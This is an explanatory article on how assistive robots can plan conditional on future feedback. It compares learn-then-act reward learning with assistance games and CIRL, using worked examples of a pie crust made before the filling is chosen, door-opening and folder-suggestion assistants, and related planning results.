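# Planning conditional on future feedback: why a robot can act before it knows what a person wants

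## Two ways to build a robot that does not know what you want

Planning conditional on future feedback means choosing what to do now based on what one expects to learn later. In robotics and artificial intelligence, the phrase covers machines that act for a person before they have full information about her preferences. For example, a household robot might make a pie crust while its owner is at work, then ask about the filling when she gets home. The idea is part of research on assistive machines and on value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objectives match those of the people it serves. Writers in this field call any such machine a "robot", even if it is software.

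Whether a robot can form such a plan depends on how its designers connect learning what the person wants with doing it. In the learn-then-act pipeline, which many papers call reward learning, the robot finishes learning before it starts acting. The alternative, called assistance, uses a single decision rule for both learning and acting from beginning to end. Both designs rely on the same few concepts.

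### One kitchen, two recipes

A small cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) can illustrate all the definitions. A person and a robot make a meal out of bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At each step, each of them can prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. The robot has no information about which meal she wants. The task assumes she cannot tell it, to reflect the trouble people have in spelling out what they want.

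A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. In this kitchen, the right meal scores 1 and anything else scores 0. θ (theta) stands for the unknown facts that determine the reward function. Here θ is either "sandwich" or "soup", but in other problems it may be a number or a long list of numbers. The robot's belief, b(θ), is the probability it assigns to each possible value of θ. Feedback is anything the person says or does that the robot can learn about θ from, such as reaching for a tomato. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, given what the robot has observed so far.

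The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model for acting in steps when part of the situation is hidden. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to such problems in AI. A POMDP has seven parts: the possible states, the actions, the possible observations, the probabilities with which actions change the state, the probabilities with which states produce observations, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. In the kitchen, the state consists of the food on the counter, which the robot can see, and the recipe in the person's head, which it can't. The person is part of the environment, much as an oven would be, and the robot observes her actions. Malik and colleagues point out that this treatment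 is sound as long as she chooses her actions based on the recipe and the food already prepared, without regard to what the robot has done or will do.

In a POMDP the agent's behaviour takes the form of a conditional plan: an action a for now, plus a rule v that assigns a further plan to every observation z that might come next. One such plan for the kitchen is to prepare meat now, then follow with bread if the person takes bread, with tomatoes if she takes tomatoes, and with nothing if she takes meat. The value of a plan in state x is

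value(plan, x) = r(x) + γ · Σ P(x′, z | x, a) · value(v(z), x′),

where the sum runs over all next states x′ and observations z. The value of the plan under a belief is the average of this quantity over the states, weighted by their probabilities. The term that matters for acting early is v(z). The robot's later behaviour depends on what it will have observed by then, so the information it expects to receive already counts in the comparison between actions it can take today.

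### Updating a belief, once, with numbers

When the person acts, the robot revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(human action | state, θ).

This rule multiplies the old probability of each θ by the chance that someone with that θ would have done what the person just did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses the same rule to update a belief over a person's goals. The method needs only a model that gives the probability of each action under each goal, and it does not assume that the person acts optimally. The belief is as accurate as that model.

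Suppose the robot initially considers soup and a sandwich equally likely, the robot and the person take turns, and the person picks at random among the units her recipe still lacks. The robot picks meat first, which is safe because both recipes need exactly one unit of it. This is a preparatory action, which is an action the robot takes before it knows θ because it helps under many or all of the possible values. The person then picks bread. If she wants a sandwich, only bread was missing, so she was certain to pick it. If she wants soup, one unit of bread and two of tomatoes were missing, so she had a one in three chance of picking bread.

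| θ | Belief before | Chance of bread under θ | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sandwich | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| soup | 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

If she had taken tomatoes, the robot's probability that she wants soup would have gone straight to 1, because this model assumes that someone who wants a sandwich never takes tomatoes. That is too confident for real people, who sometimes make mistakes. If she wanted a sandwich but took tomatoes by accident, the robot would become certain that she wanted soup, and no later evidence could correct it. A common remedy is to model the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means she picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the action's expected value to her and β sets how reliably she picks the better one.

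### The learn-then-act pipeline

The pipeline begins with a learning stage, which uses questions, demonstrations or comparisons to estimate the person's reward function. An acting stage then chooses whatever scores best under that estimate. The classic case is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Typically, a person steers the robot through the whole task by remote control, the algorithm works out which reward function would make that behaviour sensible, and the robot later does the task alone.

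The acting stage need not treat its estimate as certain. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained on the podcast TalkRL that the learning stage can pass on a distribution over reward functions, and the acting stage can then maximise the average reward or, more cautiously, something closer to the worst case. The pipeline can therefore represent uncertainty but has no way to reduce it, because once the acting stage starts, the robot cannot ask questions and receives no more feedback.

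Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best acting stage in that position maximises reward for the average θ. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and the robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Suppose the learning stage has left θ equally likely to lie anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. The average is 1/2, at which 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of one kind only 45, so the robot makes 50 of each. But if the true θ is 0.35, 90 staples would have been worth 58.5. One more answer from the person would have been worth getting, but the acting stage has no way to get it.

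The same thing happens in the kitchen if the learning stage ends after the person has taken bread and the robot has to finish alone. The robot puts the probability that the person wants a sandwich at 0.75, so it adds the second slice and serves the right meal three times out of four.

Alternating between learning and acting, with ten steps of each at a time, does not solve the problem, because during each stretch of acting the robot still plans as if its current estimate were final. It therefore has no reason to leave a job half done until the next answer comes in. Shah told TalkRL that people suggested alternating so often that he and his co-authors named it "interactive reward learning" in order to explain why it falls short.

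### Assistance

In the assistance design, the person knows θ, the robot does not, and the same reward function scores both of them. The person is part of the robot's environment, and her behaviour is evidence about θ because it depends on θ. A single policy chooses all the robot's actions, including questions. A question takes up a turn, may annoy the person, and produces an observation. The robot asks when the best plan that includes the question has a higher expected value than the best plan without it, so it needs no separate instruction to seek information.

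In the earlier example, the counter holds one unit of meat and one of bread, and the robot's belief that the person wants a sandwich is 0.75. An assistance policy can compare adding bread now with waiting a turn. If the robot waits, a person who wants a sandwich adds the last slice herself. One who wants soup adds tomatoes, and the robot then adds the other unit. Both get the right meal, a little later. With discount factor γ, waiting is worth 0.75γ + 0.25γ², compared with 0.75 for adding bread at once, so waiting is better when γ is above roughly 0.79. The sample plan quoted earlier, which follows bread with bread, is therefore the best reply only when γ is below that threshold. The assistance policy uses the same belief that led the pipeline to serve the wrong meal one time in four, but its calculation includes the person's next move.

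These figures describe a robot that computes the best plan exactly, which is rarely feasible. Shah said on TalkRL that his comparison assumes optimal agents, and that tracking a probability for every reward function a person might have soon becomes unmanageable.

### From hidden goals to assistance games

The model is older than its current name. The first version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the goal of the person the assistant helps. Their 2014 article developed this into the hidden-goal Markov decision process. At the start of an episode, the person picks a goal from a finite list, perhaps a dish to cook or a folder to open, and keeps it until the end. The person and the assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but never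 the goal, and it can always choose to do nothing. Fern and colleagues did not let the assistant ask questions in their experiments, though they thought a small amount of look-ahead would be enough to handle them.

In that model the person acts as if the assistant were not there. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) drops this assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a game for two players, a human and a robot, with identical payoffs. The game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and θ. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only the distribution it was drawn from. At every step both players see the state, choose an action, and see what the other chose. A solution is a pair of policies that together earn the most reward. Because both players' payoffs depend on θ, the human has a reason to teach it and the robot has a reason to learn it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic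 Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" to this incentive to behave informatively.

The office supplies example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the human first makes two items while the robot watches. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1.00, so if she considered only her own output, she would make staples. A robot that assumes she is an expert acting this way would then infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. The two choices are equally good at θ = 41/92, where 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each item. This is the lower end of the range in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that she should make one of each.

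Teaching complicates the mathematics because a person who chooses her actions to influence the robot's belief will change her behaviour when the robot's plan changes, so the robot can't treat her as part of a fixed environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game can still be converted into a POMDP by imagining a coordinator who gives the robot an action and the human a rule that specifies her action for each θ. They also proved that the robot can play optimally while remembering only the current state and its belief. But with four actions for each player and two recipes, the coordinator has to consider 64 combinations of robot action and human rule at each step, and with ten recipes, more than four million. Malik and colleagues reduced this number to the robot's own four actions by working out the human's best reply inside the calculation.

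Dylan Hadfield-Menell later described CIRL on the podcast AXRP as the simplest member of a broader family called assistance games. To contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, he imagined a robot that learns a person's reward function by watching her morning routine. If the robot naively adopted that reward function as its own, it would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In the cooperative version, it makes the coffee while she washes her face. He also cautioned that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis, and that building today's systems as solutions to such a game would not by itself make advanced AI safe.

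Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah told TalkRL that the models were not new and that he wanted to explain what was so attractive about them. The paper formally defines both designs and shows that an assistance problem becomes equivalent to reward learning when all communication is confined to an opening phase and all useful work to a later one. Reward learning is therefore a restricted case of assistance, and the restriction rules out plans conditional on future feedback. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 paper also showed that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the robot's best response amounts to solving a single-agent POMDP. Fern and colleagues had also started by treating the person as part of the environment, and this is the sense of "assistance" that is most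 useful for planning.

### How a system is trained and how it behaves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots, is easy to confuse with the learn-then-act pipeline because it seems to put learning before acting. People rate a model's outputs, developers fit a reward function to the ratings, and the model then practises until it scores well. Laidlaw and colleagues accordingly present assistance games as the alternative to RLHF, and argue that rewarding a model for single replies that people rate highly discourages it from asking what the user meant.

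On TalkRL, Shah instead uses "reward learning" and "assistance" to describe how a finished system behaves, and "learning from human feedback" to describe how it was trained. The same training methods can produce either kind of behaviour. If raters give low scores to well-timed questions, the model may learn to settle on a guess and pursue it. If they judge whole conversations by their outcomes, the model may learn to do the safe part of a job, ask, and then finish. On this view, the objection from Laidlaw and colleagues concerns what raters usually get to see, and it doesn't settle what RLHF could produce under different ratings. To tell which design a trained system follows, one has to check whether it acts differently now when it can expect an answer later.

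## A pie crust made before the filling is chosen

Shah and his co-authors illustrated planning conditional on future feedback with a pie-baking example, which Shah retold on TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who may want apple, blueberry or cherry. She is at the office, where the robot cannot talk to her, and if it guessed the filling it would probably guess wrong. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and add it.

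This is a conditional plan of the kind defined earlier. The action for now is making the crust, and the rule for later assigns a filling to each answer Alice might give. The robot only has to expect that she will answer and that every answer it considers possible will call for a crust, so it does not have to predict which one she will give.

A robot can also help with a pie without planning in this way. In *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, Freedman, Levine and colleagues describe a household robot that sees a person take blueberries out of the refrigerator and infers, based on previous mornings, that she is making a blueberry pie. It then preheats the oven and fetches supplies while she works. She would need nine steps alone, but together they need six. Freedman and colleagues define a robot's helpfulness as the effort it saves, which here is three steps, or a third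 of the total. Their robot has already inferred which pie she is making when it starts to help, so a learn-then-act pipeline could do the same job. Alice's robot has to start without such a clue. Either robot could sensibly fetch a pie plate, but Alice's would do so because she will need one whichever pie she picks.

### Why the pipeline has no room for this plan

A reward learning pipeline cannot produce the plan of making the crust before the filling is chosen, because reward learning is equivalent to assistance in which all the communication happens before any of the work. On TalkRL, Shah called this restricted case "two-phase communicative assistance".

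The two are equivalent because each can be turned into the other. The best assistance policy for a problem with these two phases can be split at the boundary into a learning stage and an acting stage. Before the boundary, the robot can only communicate, and it ends this phase with a belief about θ. After the boundary, it observes nothing more about θ, so its belief stays the same and the rest of the policy only has to maximise expected reward under that belief. Conversely, the two stages of a pipeline, run one after the other, make up an assistance policy for such a problem.

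Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had made a similar cut in 2016. In their "apprenticeship" version of the cooperative game, the human and the robot take turns during a learning phase, and the robot then acts alone during a deployment phase. Their result that the robot should then act on the average θ depends on this cut. For any sequence of states s and actions a that does not depend on θ, the expected reward is

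Σ_θ b(θ) · Σ_t R(s_t, a_t; θ) = Σ_t Σ_θ b(θ) · R(s_t, a_t; θ).

The robot can therefore average the reward function over θ and then plan. This works only because b(θ) stays the same throughout. If an answer arrived halfway, the robot's later actions could depend on it and so, indirectly, on θ. Averaging at the start would then leave out the best plans.

To make Alice's pie, the robot has to make the crust, ask about the filling, and then finish the pie. It can't do this if it must ask all its questions in a communication phase before it starts cooking in the action phase. Under the averaged reward function, each finished pie is worth a third as much as the right pie and an empty crust is worth nothing, so a robot that maximises this average has no reason to stop after making the crust and wait for someone to come home.

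A pipeline must therefore either put off all the work until Alice is home and has answered, or end the learning stage without her and guess. Some software can only guess. Laidlaw and colleagues gave the example of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which in the autocomplete form they discussed could not ask for clarification when a task was ambiguous.

### What the early start is worth

Some invented numbers let us compare the robot's options. The right pie is worth 10 to Alice and a wrong one 0, and each hour she waits at home lowers the total by 1. She gets home at hour 2. The crust takes two hours, and filling and baking take one more. The robot considers the three fillings equally likely, and for now we assume Alice always answers when it asks.

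If the robot waits for Alice's answer before it starts, it begins the crust at hour 2 and serves the right pie at hour 5. She has waited three hours by then, so the pie is worth 7. If it guesses at hour 0, it serves a pie at hour 3 that is right a third of the time, which is worth 10/3 − 1, or about 2.33, on average. If it makes the crust first and asks at hour 2, it serves the right pie at hour 3, which is worth 9. The table breaks these results down by Alice's wish, with apple as the guess.

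| What Alice wants | Wait for her answer | Guess apple now | Crust first |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| blueberry | 7 | −1 | 9 |
| cherry | 7 | −1 | 9 |
| average | 7 | 2.33 | 9 |

The robot that guesses apple is ready to add the filling at hour 2, just as Alice walks in, and it adds apples without asking her. Until then it has acted exactly as the robot that makes the crust first. The two differ only in whether the filling depends on her answer.

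This difference can be written as a change in the order of two operations. Let U(f, θ) be what a pie with filling f is worth to Alice if her wishes are θ. Without an answer, the robot has to choose one filling for all the cases, and the best it can get is

max_f Σ_θ b(θ) · U(f, θ) = 10/3.

With an answer, it chooses a filling separately in each case, and gets

Σ_θ b(θ) · max_f U(f, θ) = 10.

The second figure can never be lower than the first, because a robot that hears the answer could always ignore it and use the filling it would have used anyway. The difference, 6.67, is what the answer is worth. It shrinks as the robot's guesses get better. If the robot were 80% sure that Alice wanted apple, making the crust first would still be worth 9, but guessing now would be worth 7, as much as waiting, so the answer would be worth only 2.

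If Alice had been able to answer a text message at hour 0, the robot could have asked first, worked without a break, and served the right pie at hour 3. That would again be worth 9, and a pipeline can do it. The assistance policy gains from being able to act before it has learned θ only if the answer comes after the work could have started. Its advantage over waiting then depends on how much useful work the robot can do before the answer comes. If Alice came home at hour 1, the crust would be half finished, and making the crust first would be worth 8, compared with 7 for waiting. If she came home at hour 6, the values would be 9 and 7, the same as for hour 2, because the robot can do only two hours of work without her answer.

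So far, Alice has always answered. Suppose instead that she answers with probability q, perhaps because she sometimes comes home on a long phone call, and that the robot guesses a filling if she doesn't. The three options are then worth:

- crust first: 2.33 + 6.67q
- waiting: 0.33 + 6.67q
- guessing now: 2.33

Crust first beats waiting by 2, whatever q is, and this gap is the value of doing the work early. Under both plans the robot hears the same answer or makes the same guess, but with the crust ready it serves the pie two hours sooner. Crust first beats guessing now by 6.67q, which is the value of an answer multiplied by the chance of getting one. This second gap is the value of leaving the filling open. It is zero if Alice never answers, because the robot that made the crust first then has to guess too.

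If the robot couldn't start on the crust, it would have to choose between guessing now and waiting. Waiting is better only if q is above 0.3, so the robot would need a good estimate of how likely Alice is to answer. With the crust option, it doesn't need that estimate at hour 0, because it should start on the crust whatever q is. It can then decide what to do next based on what happens at hour 2.

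### When Alice may not want a pie at all

In the example so far, making the crust first dominates waiting, meaning that it does at least as well under every θ the robot considers possible, whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry pie. Freedman and colleagues point out that an action's helpfulness depends on the task. Boiling water is of no use to someone making a blueberry pie but a great help if she is making spaghetti. Establishing dominance therefore requires checking the action against each possible task.

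Now add a chance p that Alice wants no pie, because she had cake at the office, say. A wasted crust costs 3. If the robot waits, it learns this at hour 2 and has lost nothing. If it has made the crust, it has to throw it away. With Alice certain to answer again, the two options are worth:

- crust first: 9(1 − p) − 3p = 9 − 12p
- waiting: 7(1 − p) = 7 − 7p

Crust first no longer dominates waiting, however small p is, because there is now one θ under which it ends at −3 and waiting ends at 0. But it still has the higher expected value when 2(1 − p) is greater than 3p, or when p is below 0.4. At p = 0.1, the expected value is 7.8 for crust first and 6.3 for waiting. At p = 0.4 both are 4.2, and above that the robot should wait. In general, if an early start saves s when the work turns out to be useful and loses w when it does not, the robot should start early as long as the chance of waste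 is below s/(s + w).

The robot needs different information to know that an action is good under every reward function than to know that it is good on average. To know that making the crust first dominates waiting, it needs a complete list of what Alice might want, but no probabilities. It could wrongly believe that cherry was nearly certain and still lose nothing by making the crust. To know that making the crust first is better on average, it also needs a reasonable estimate of p. If it puts p at 0.2, it expects crust first to be worth 6.6 and waiting 5.6, so it makes the crust. If Alice actually wants no pie on six evenings out of ten, the true averages are 1.8 and 2.8, and the robot loses an average of 1 per evening by starting early.

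The difference between the two also matters when the robot is cautious. A robot that judges each option by its worst outcome would start the crust in the first version of the example, since the worst outcome is 9 with the crust and 7 with waiting. Once it considers "no pie" possible, even at one in a thousand, the worst outcomes become −3 with the crust and 0 with waiting, so it waits. Such a small chance barely affects a robot that maximises expected value. In real kitchens, few actions strictly dominate waiting, because the person might want nothing, and flour and electricity cost money. The robot will therefore have to judge most preparatory actions by their average outcome.

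The threshold of 0.4 also depends on two assumptions. The first is that a wasted crust is a small loss that doesn't limit what the robot can do later. Irreversible actions can cause much larger losses. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) addresses this problem by modeling a robot that, like Alice's, can learn nothing about the reward function until a set time. The second assumption is that Alice will give the same answer whether or not she sees a finished crust on the counter when she comes in.

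### Running the pipeline again after each answer

A robot that reruns the pipeline after each answer still plans as if each estimate were final. With the numbers above, this does no harm, and the robot does as well as it would with the assistance policy.

At hour 0, the acting stage compares plans as if no answer would ever come. Making an apple pie is worth 2.33 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot starts on the crust. At hour 2, Alice comes home and says "cherry". The learning stage updates the estimate, the acting stage switches to cherry, and Alice gets the right pie at hour 3. The robot had been following a plan for an apple pie, but the first two hours of work are the same for either pie.

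The result is partly luck because it depends on the learning stage running at hour 2, before the apples go in. The acting stage cannot arrange this because it cannot ask questions. A designer who schedules the learning stage for hour 2 because she knows when Alice gets home has made the conditional plan herself. Separating the learning stage also makes it hard to choose which questions to ask. Shah imagined a new household robot that asks its owner when she likes to have dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions are relevant to her reward function, but choosing the ones worth her time requires an estimate of what the robot is likely to do next.

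Even with perfect scheduling, small changes to the example can make the rerun pipeline fail. Suppose a wrong pie is worth −5 instead of 0. The best guess is then worth (10 − 5 − 5)/3 − 1 = −1, and a crust with no filling is worth −3. Doing nothing is worth 0, so at hour 0 the acting stage does nothing. It starts on the crust only when Alice has answered, and she gets her pie at hour 5, worth 7. An assistance policy would make the crust at once and get 9, because its plan never includes baking a wrong pie. The rerun pipeline loses two hours because its acting stage plans as if it will have to guess the filling.

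The rerun pipeline can also make the opposite mistake and commit too early. Suppose wrong pies are again worth 0, and the robot can also make a crust with cheddar in it, which raises the value of an apple pie to 11 but spoils the other two. If no answer is coming, the best plan is an apple pie with a cheddar crust, worth 11/3 − 1, or about 2.67, so the rerun pipeline makes that crust. A third of the time Alice wants apple, and the result is worth 10. Otherwise the robot throws the crust away, which loses 3, and starts again, which leaves 4. The average is 6, which is worse than the 7.33 from a pipeline that waits for the answer.

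| Version of the example | Best plan with no answer | Pipeline rerun after the answer | Plain crust first, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| original numbers | 2.33 | 9 | 9 |
| a wrong pie costs 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| cheddar crust available | 2.67 | 6 | 9 |

Control engineers call this way of planning open-loop feedback control. Lauri and Ritala (2015), in *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation*, used it for a mobile robot that maps unfamiliar surroundings. The robot works out the best fixed sequence of actions given its current beliefs, carries out the first action, updates its beliefs from what it sees, and computes a new sequence. They cite a theorem that this is never worse, on average, than finishing the original sequence. Consistent with this, the rerun pipeline beats the best plan with no answer in every row of the table. The theorem does not rule out the loss in the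 last row, because waiting for Alice and then using the filling she names is not a fixed sequence. Lauri and Ritala also give an upper limit on how far this method can fall short of the best conditional policy. That limit is the largest possible difference between any two policies, so it gives little reassurance, though they expect the actual loss to be smaller in most cases.

Rerunning changes what the robot does after an answer, but doesn't change its choice of first action. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. A planner that scores "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" as separate plans rates both as risky. A planner that can score "enter, then take whichever passage is open" gives entering a higher value, so it may take a route that the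 first planner avoids.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-step example. An agent goes up or down, and then up or down again. Going down first earns 20 whatever it does next. Going up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one, the next move has to be up to earn 30, in the other it has to be down, and the wrong move earns nothing. Every fixed plan that starts with up earns 15 on average, so the best fixed plan starts with down and earns 20. An agent that expects to see where it has landed goes up and earns 30 every time. Replanning after the first move doesn't help an agent that started with the best fixed plan, because it has already gone down.

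Nuijten and de Vries tested the difference in a simulated maze. Five squares form a ring, and the goal is equally likely to be either of two of them. A cue outside the ring reveals which, but visiting it takes a move, and the agent lands on a random square of the ring when it leaves. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a wrong square, or it can take a safe exit worth 0.33. To use the cue, it has to plan a next move that depends on where it lands, because a move fixed in advance suits only one of the five squares.

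Two planners that could make planned moves depend on where they would land, and that also valued information, reached the right goal in 98 and 95 of 100 episodes. Nuijten and de Vries then made one change to the planner that scored 98, so that its planned moves could no longer depend on where it would land. It still visited the cue in every episode and replanned after every step, but it reached the goal in only 1 of 100 episodes. A standard planner that scores fixed sequences of moves reached it in 12.

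The maze was deliberately hard for planners with fixed sequences, so these figures don't show how much a rerun pipeline loses in ordinary tasks. Another planner in the experiment could represent conditional moves but had no separate incentive to gather information. It never visited the cue and reached the goal 44% of the time. An exact solution of the POMDP would not need this incentive, but approximate planners may.

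In Alice's kitchen, the rerun pipeline at least gets its answer on time, because she comes home at hour 2 whatever the robot does. Planning as if the current estimate were final can do more harm when the robot's own actions determine how much it learns. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) analyses a controller that acts at each step as if its current estimate were the true state. When the estimate is small, the controller takes a small action, which produces weak observations that do little to improve the estimate. How much worse this controller performs than optimal control depends on how strongly the information it gathers feeds into later estimates.

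A designer could repair the rerun pipeline by letting the acting stage take the expected answer into account and decide when to ask. The resulting system would have one policy that both acts and learns, which is the definition of assistance. The main argument for rerunning a simpler planner is that it saves computation. According to Lauri and Ritala, the number of beliefs a planner may have to consider is the product of the number of actions and the number of possible observations, raised to the power of the number of steps. With four actions and three possible answers, ten steps already give about 62 billion. Lauri and Ritala chose fixed sequences, knowing the result would be suboptimal, because this let their robot handle continuous ranges of actions and observations.

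A controller can get some of the benefit with less computation while it runs. Huh (2026), in *Amortized Feedback Planning*, writes that planning a fixed sequence of actions ignores how the controller will respond to future information, even if it replans after every measurement. He traces this point to work on control from 1974. His method first trains a policy that reacts to observations, then corrects its actions one time step at a time, working backwards from the end, and stores the result. The heavy computation happens before the controller is in use. In a thrust-control task, the stored policies came within 0.13 to 0.53% of the cost achieved by a planner that optimised its future responses while running.

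## An assistant that opens doors and suggests folders

In some versions of the Alice's kitchen example, the rerun pipeline fails because it plans as if no answer will ever come. Fern and colleagues built assistants that make the opposite assumption. At each step, the assistant plans as if it will know exactly what the person wants once the step is over. This assumption is also false, but it favours early help, such as making the pie crust, and planning this way takes far less computation than solving the full POMDP.

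In their hidden-goal model, the person's goal corresponds to θ. The assistant can do nothing on its turn, which planners call a "noop". The person's policy π(a | s, g) is the probability that she takes action a in state s when her goal is g. Her policy need not be a good one, but it can depend only on the current state and her goal.

### Estimate, average, compare

After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates its belief about her goal by Bayes' rule, using its model of her behavior, π(a | s, g). A new assistant has no record of how this person behaves, so it starts by assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational. It treats this assumption as a fixed number of imaginary observations and adds real ones after each task. If she always takes one of two equally short routes, the model gradually assigns that route a higher probability.

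The assistant then scores its possible actions. For each goal g it computes Q_g(s, a), the expected reward if it takes action a now and afterwards gives the best possible help to someone whose goal is known to be g. The score of an action is the average over goals:

score(s, a) = Σ_g P(g) · Q_g(s, a).

This method averages over goals, and engineers have also applied it to the continuous movements of robot arms. The assistant scores doing nothing like any other action, so it acts only if some action has a higher average score.

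Each Q_g assumes that later help will fit the goal, so the rule favours actions that leave later choices open. Averaging over goals picks the plain crust in all three versions of the pie example that compared the rerun pipeline with the conditional plan. However, the rule never gives the assistant a reason to spend time or effort getting information, for instance by asking a question, because it assumes the answer is about to arrive without doing so. Fern and colleagues expected this to matter little in many tasks, since a person's first few moves usually reveal her goal. Where it does matter, the assistant can search a few moves ahead, updating its belief after each simulated reply, and use the averaged score only at the end of the search.

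Computing Q_g exactly means solving a separate planning problem for every goal. Policy rollout takes less computation: it simulates how much work the person would have left if the assistant helped once and never again. Another shortcut is to keep the initial model of the person instead of solving the problems again whenever the model changes.

### A door that helps with two goals out of three

Suppose a person on a grid wants wood, food or gold, each with probability 1/3, and each is two doors away. The routes to the wood and the food both start with the east door, then split: the wood is behind a door to the north and the food behind another door to the east. The gold is behind two doors to the north. Opening a door costs her 1 and walking is free. The assistant moves first and can open one door per turn at no cost to her. If the goal became known after this turn, her remaining costs would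 be:

| Assistant's move | Wood | Food | Gold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the east door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| open the north door | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The assistant opens the east door. If she opens the north door herself, it learns that she wants gold and opens the next one for her. If she walks east, it rules out gold but still can't tell wood from food, so it has an even chance of opening the wrong door next. Her true expected cost is 1/3 for the first door plus 2/3 · 1/2 for the second, or 0.67 in total, compared with 2 without help. The score of 0.33 was too low, but the assistant still chose the best move. Opening the north door first would have given an expected cost of 1, and starting with a noop would have given 1.33.

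Now suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for gold and 0.3 each for wood and food. A pipeline that acted on its best guess would open the north door. An assistant that averages over goals would still open the east door, which helps with probability 0.6. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) lists helping with many possible goals as a separate strategy from asking questions and from helping with the most likely goals.

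Suppose again that the probabilities are equal, and that having to close a wrongly opened door adds c to the person's loss. Her average loss is then (1 + c)/3 if the assistant opens the east door now and 1 if it does nothing, so it should act only if c is below 2. The rule for the pie crust gives the same threshold, since it requires the chance of waste, 1/3, to be below s/(s + w), which here is 1/(1 + c). When c is 0, opening either door dominates waiting, but the assistant still needs the probabilities to choose between the doors.

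### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested the method in two computer games with twelve graduate students in computer science, and then on records of real file use. In the doorman game, a student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch something, and any open door closed again after one step. The assistant could open a door after each of the student's moves. Using policy rollout, it cut the total number of actions from 750 to 339, an average saving of 55%. A version that kept its initial model of the person saved 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because the student always had to open the first door. Opening a wrong door was no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant always opened one.

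In the kitchen game, the student cooked one of eight dishes from six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could take several actions in a row and ended its turn with a noop. It could fetch, mix and heat ingredients but not pour them, because pouring is irreversible. It also couldn't put anything back, so fetching the wrong ingredient made work for the student. The version with rollout saved 64% of the student's actions. A version without rollout tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others, and saved 54%.

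In a 2006 account of the project, with seven recipes, Fern and colleagues reported savings of only about 40% in the kitchen. They said the savings were lower than in the doorman game because most of the recipes shared ingredients and because putting a wrong ingredient back took effort, which made the assistant prefer a noop. Shared ingredients should make early help easier, as the crust does for Alice's pie, but a student who fetches one also reveals little about the recipe, which probably made the later steps harder to predict.

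Two design choices affect how far these savings can be trusted. The researchers assigned the goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds midway, which the model does not allow. This makes the assistant's job easier than it would be at home. They also had no data on students working alone, so they compared the assisted students with a computed optimal solution. This probably understates the savings, since people without help don't always take the shortest route.

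The third test used 810 requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. An existing program from the TaskTracer project recommended three folders and took the user straight to the first. If that was the right folder, she needed no clicks, and the other two were one click away. The program made its recommendations once and chose only from folders she had used before and their parent folders. The new assistant chose from every folder and revised its list after each of her moves. A simulated user accepted any recommendation that shortened her path, so a parent folder, like the east door, could help with several destinations at once.

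| Average clicks per request | Recommend once | Revise after each move |
|---|---|---|
| folders used before | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| all folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The two changes together saved 10% of the clicks that the existing program needed. That program had already made the bigger improvement over the Windows default, which takes 2.6 clicks on average. Revising the list saved 0.03 clicks when the assistant could recommend only familiar folders and 0.08 when it could recommend any folder. The simulated user didn't spend time reading the suggestions, so the click counts leave out the time a real person would spend reading a changing list.

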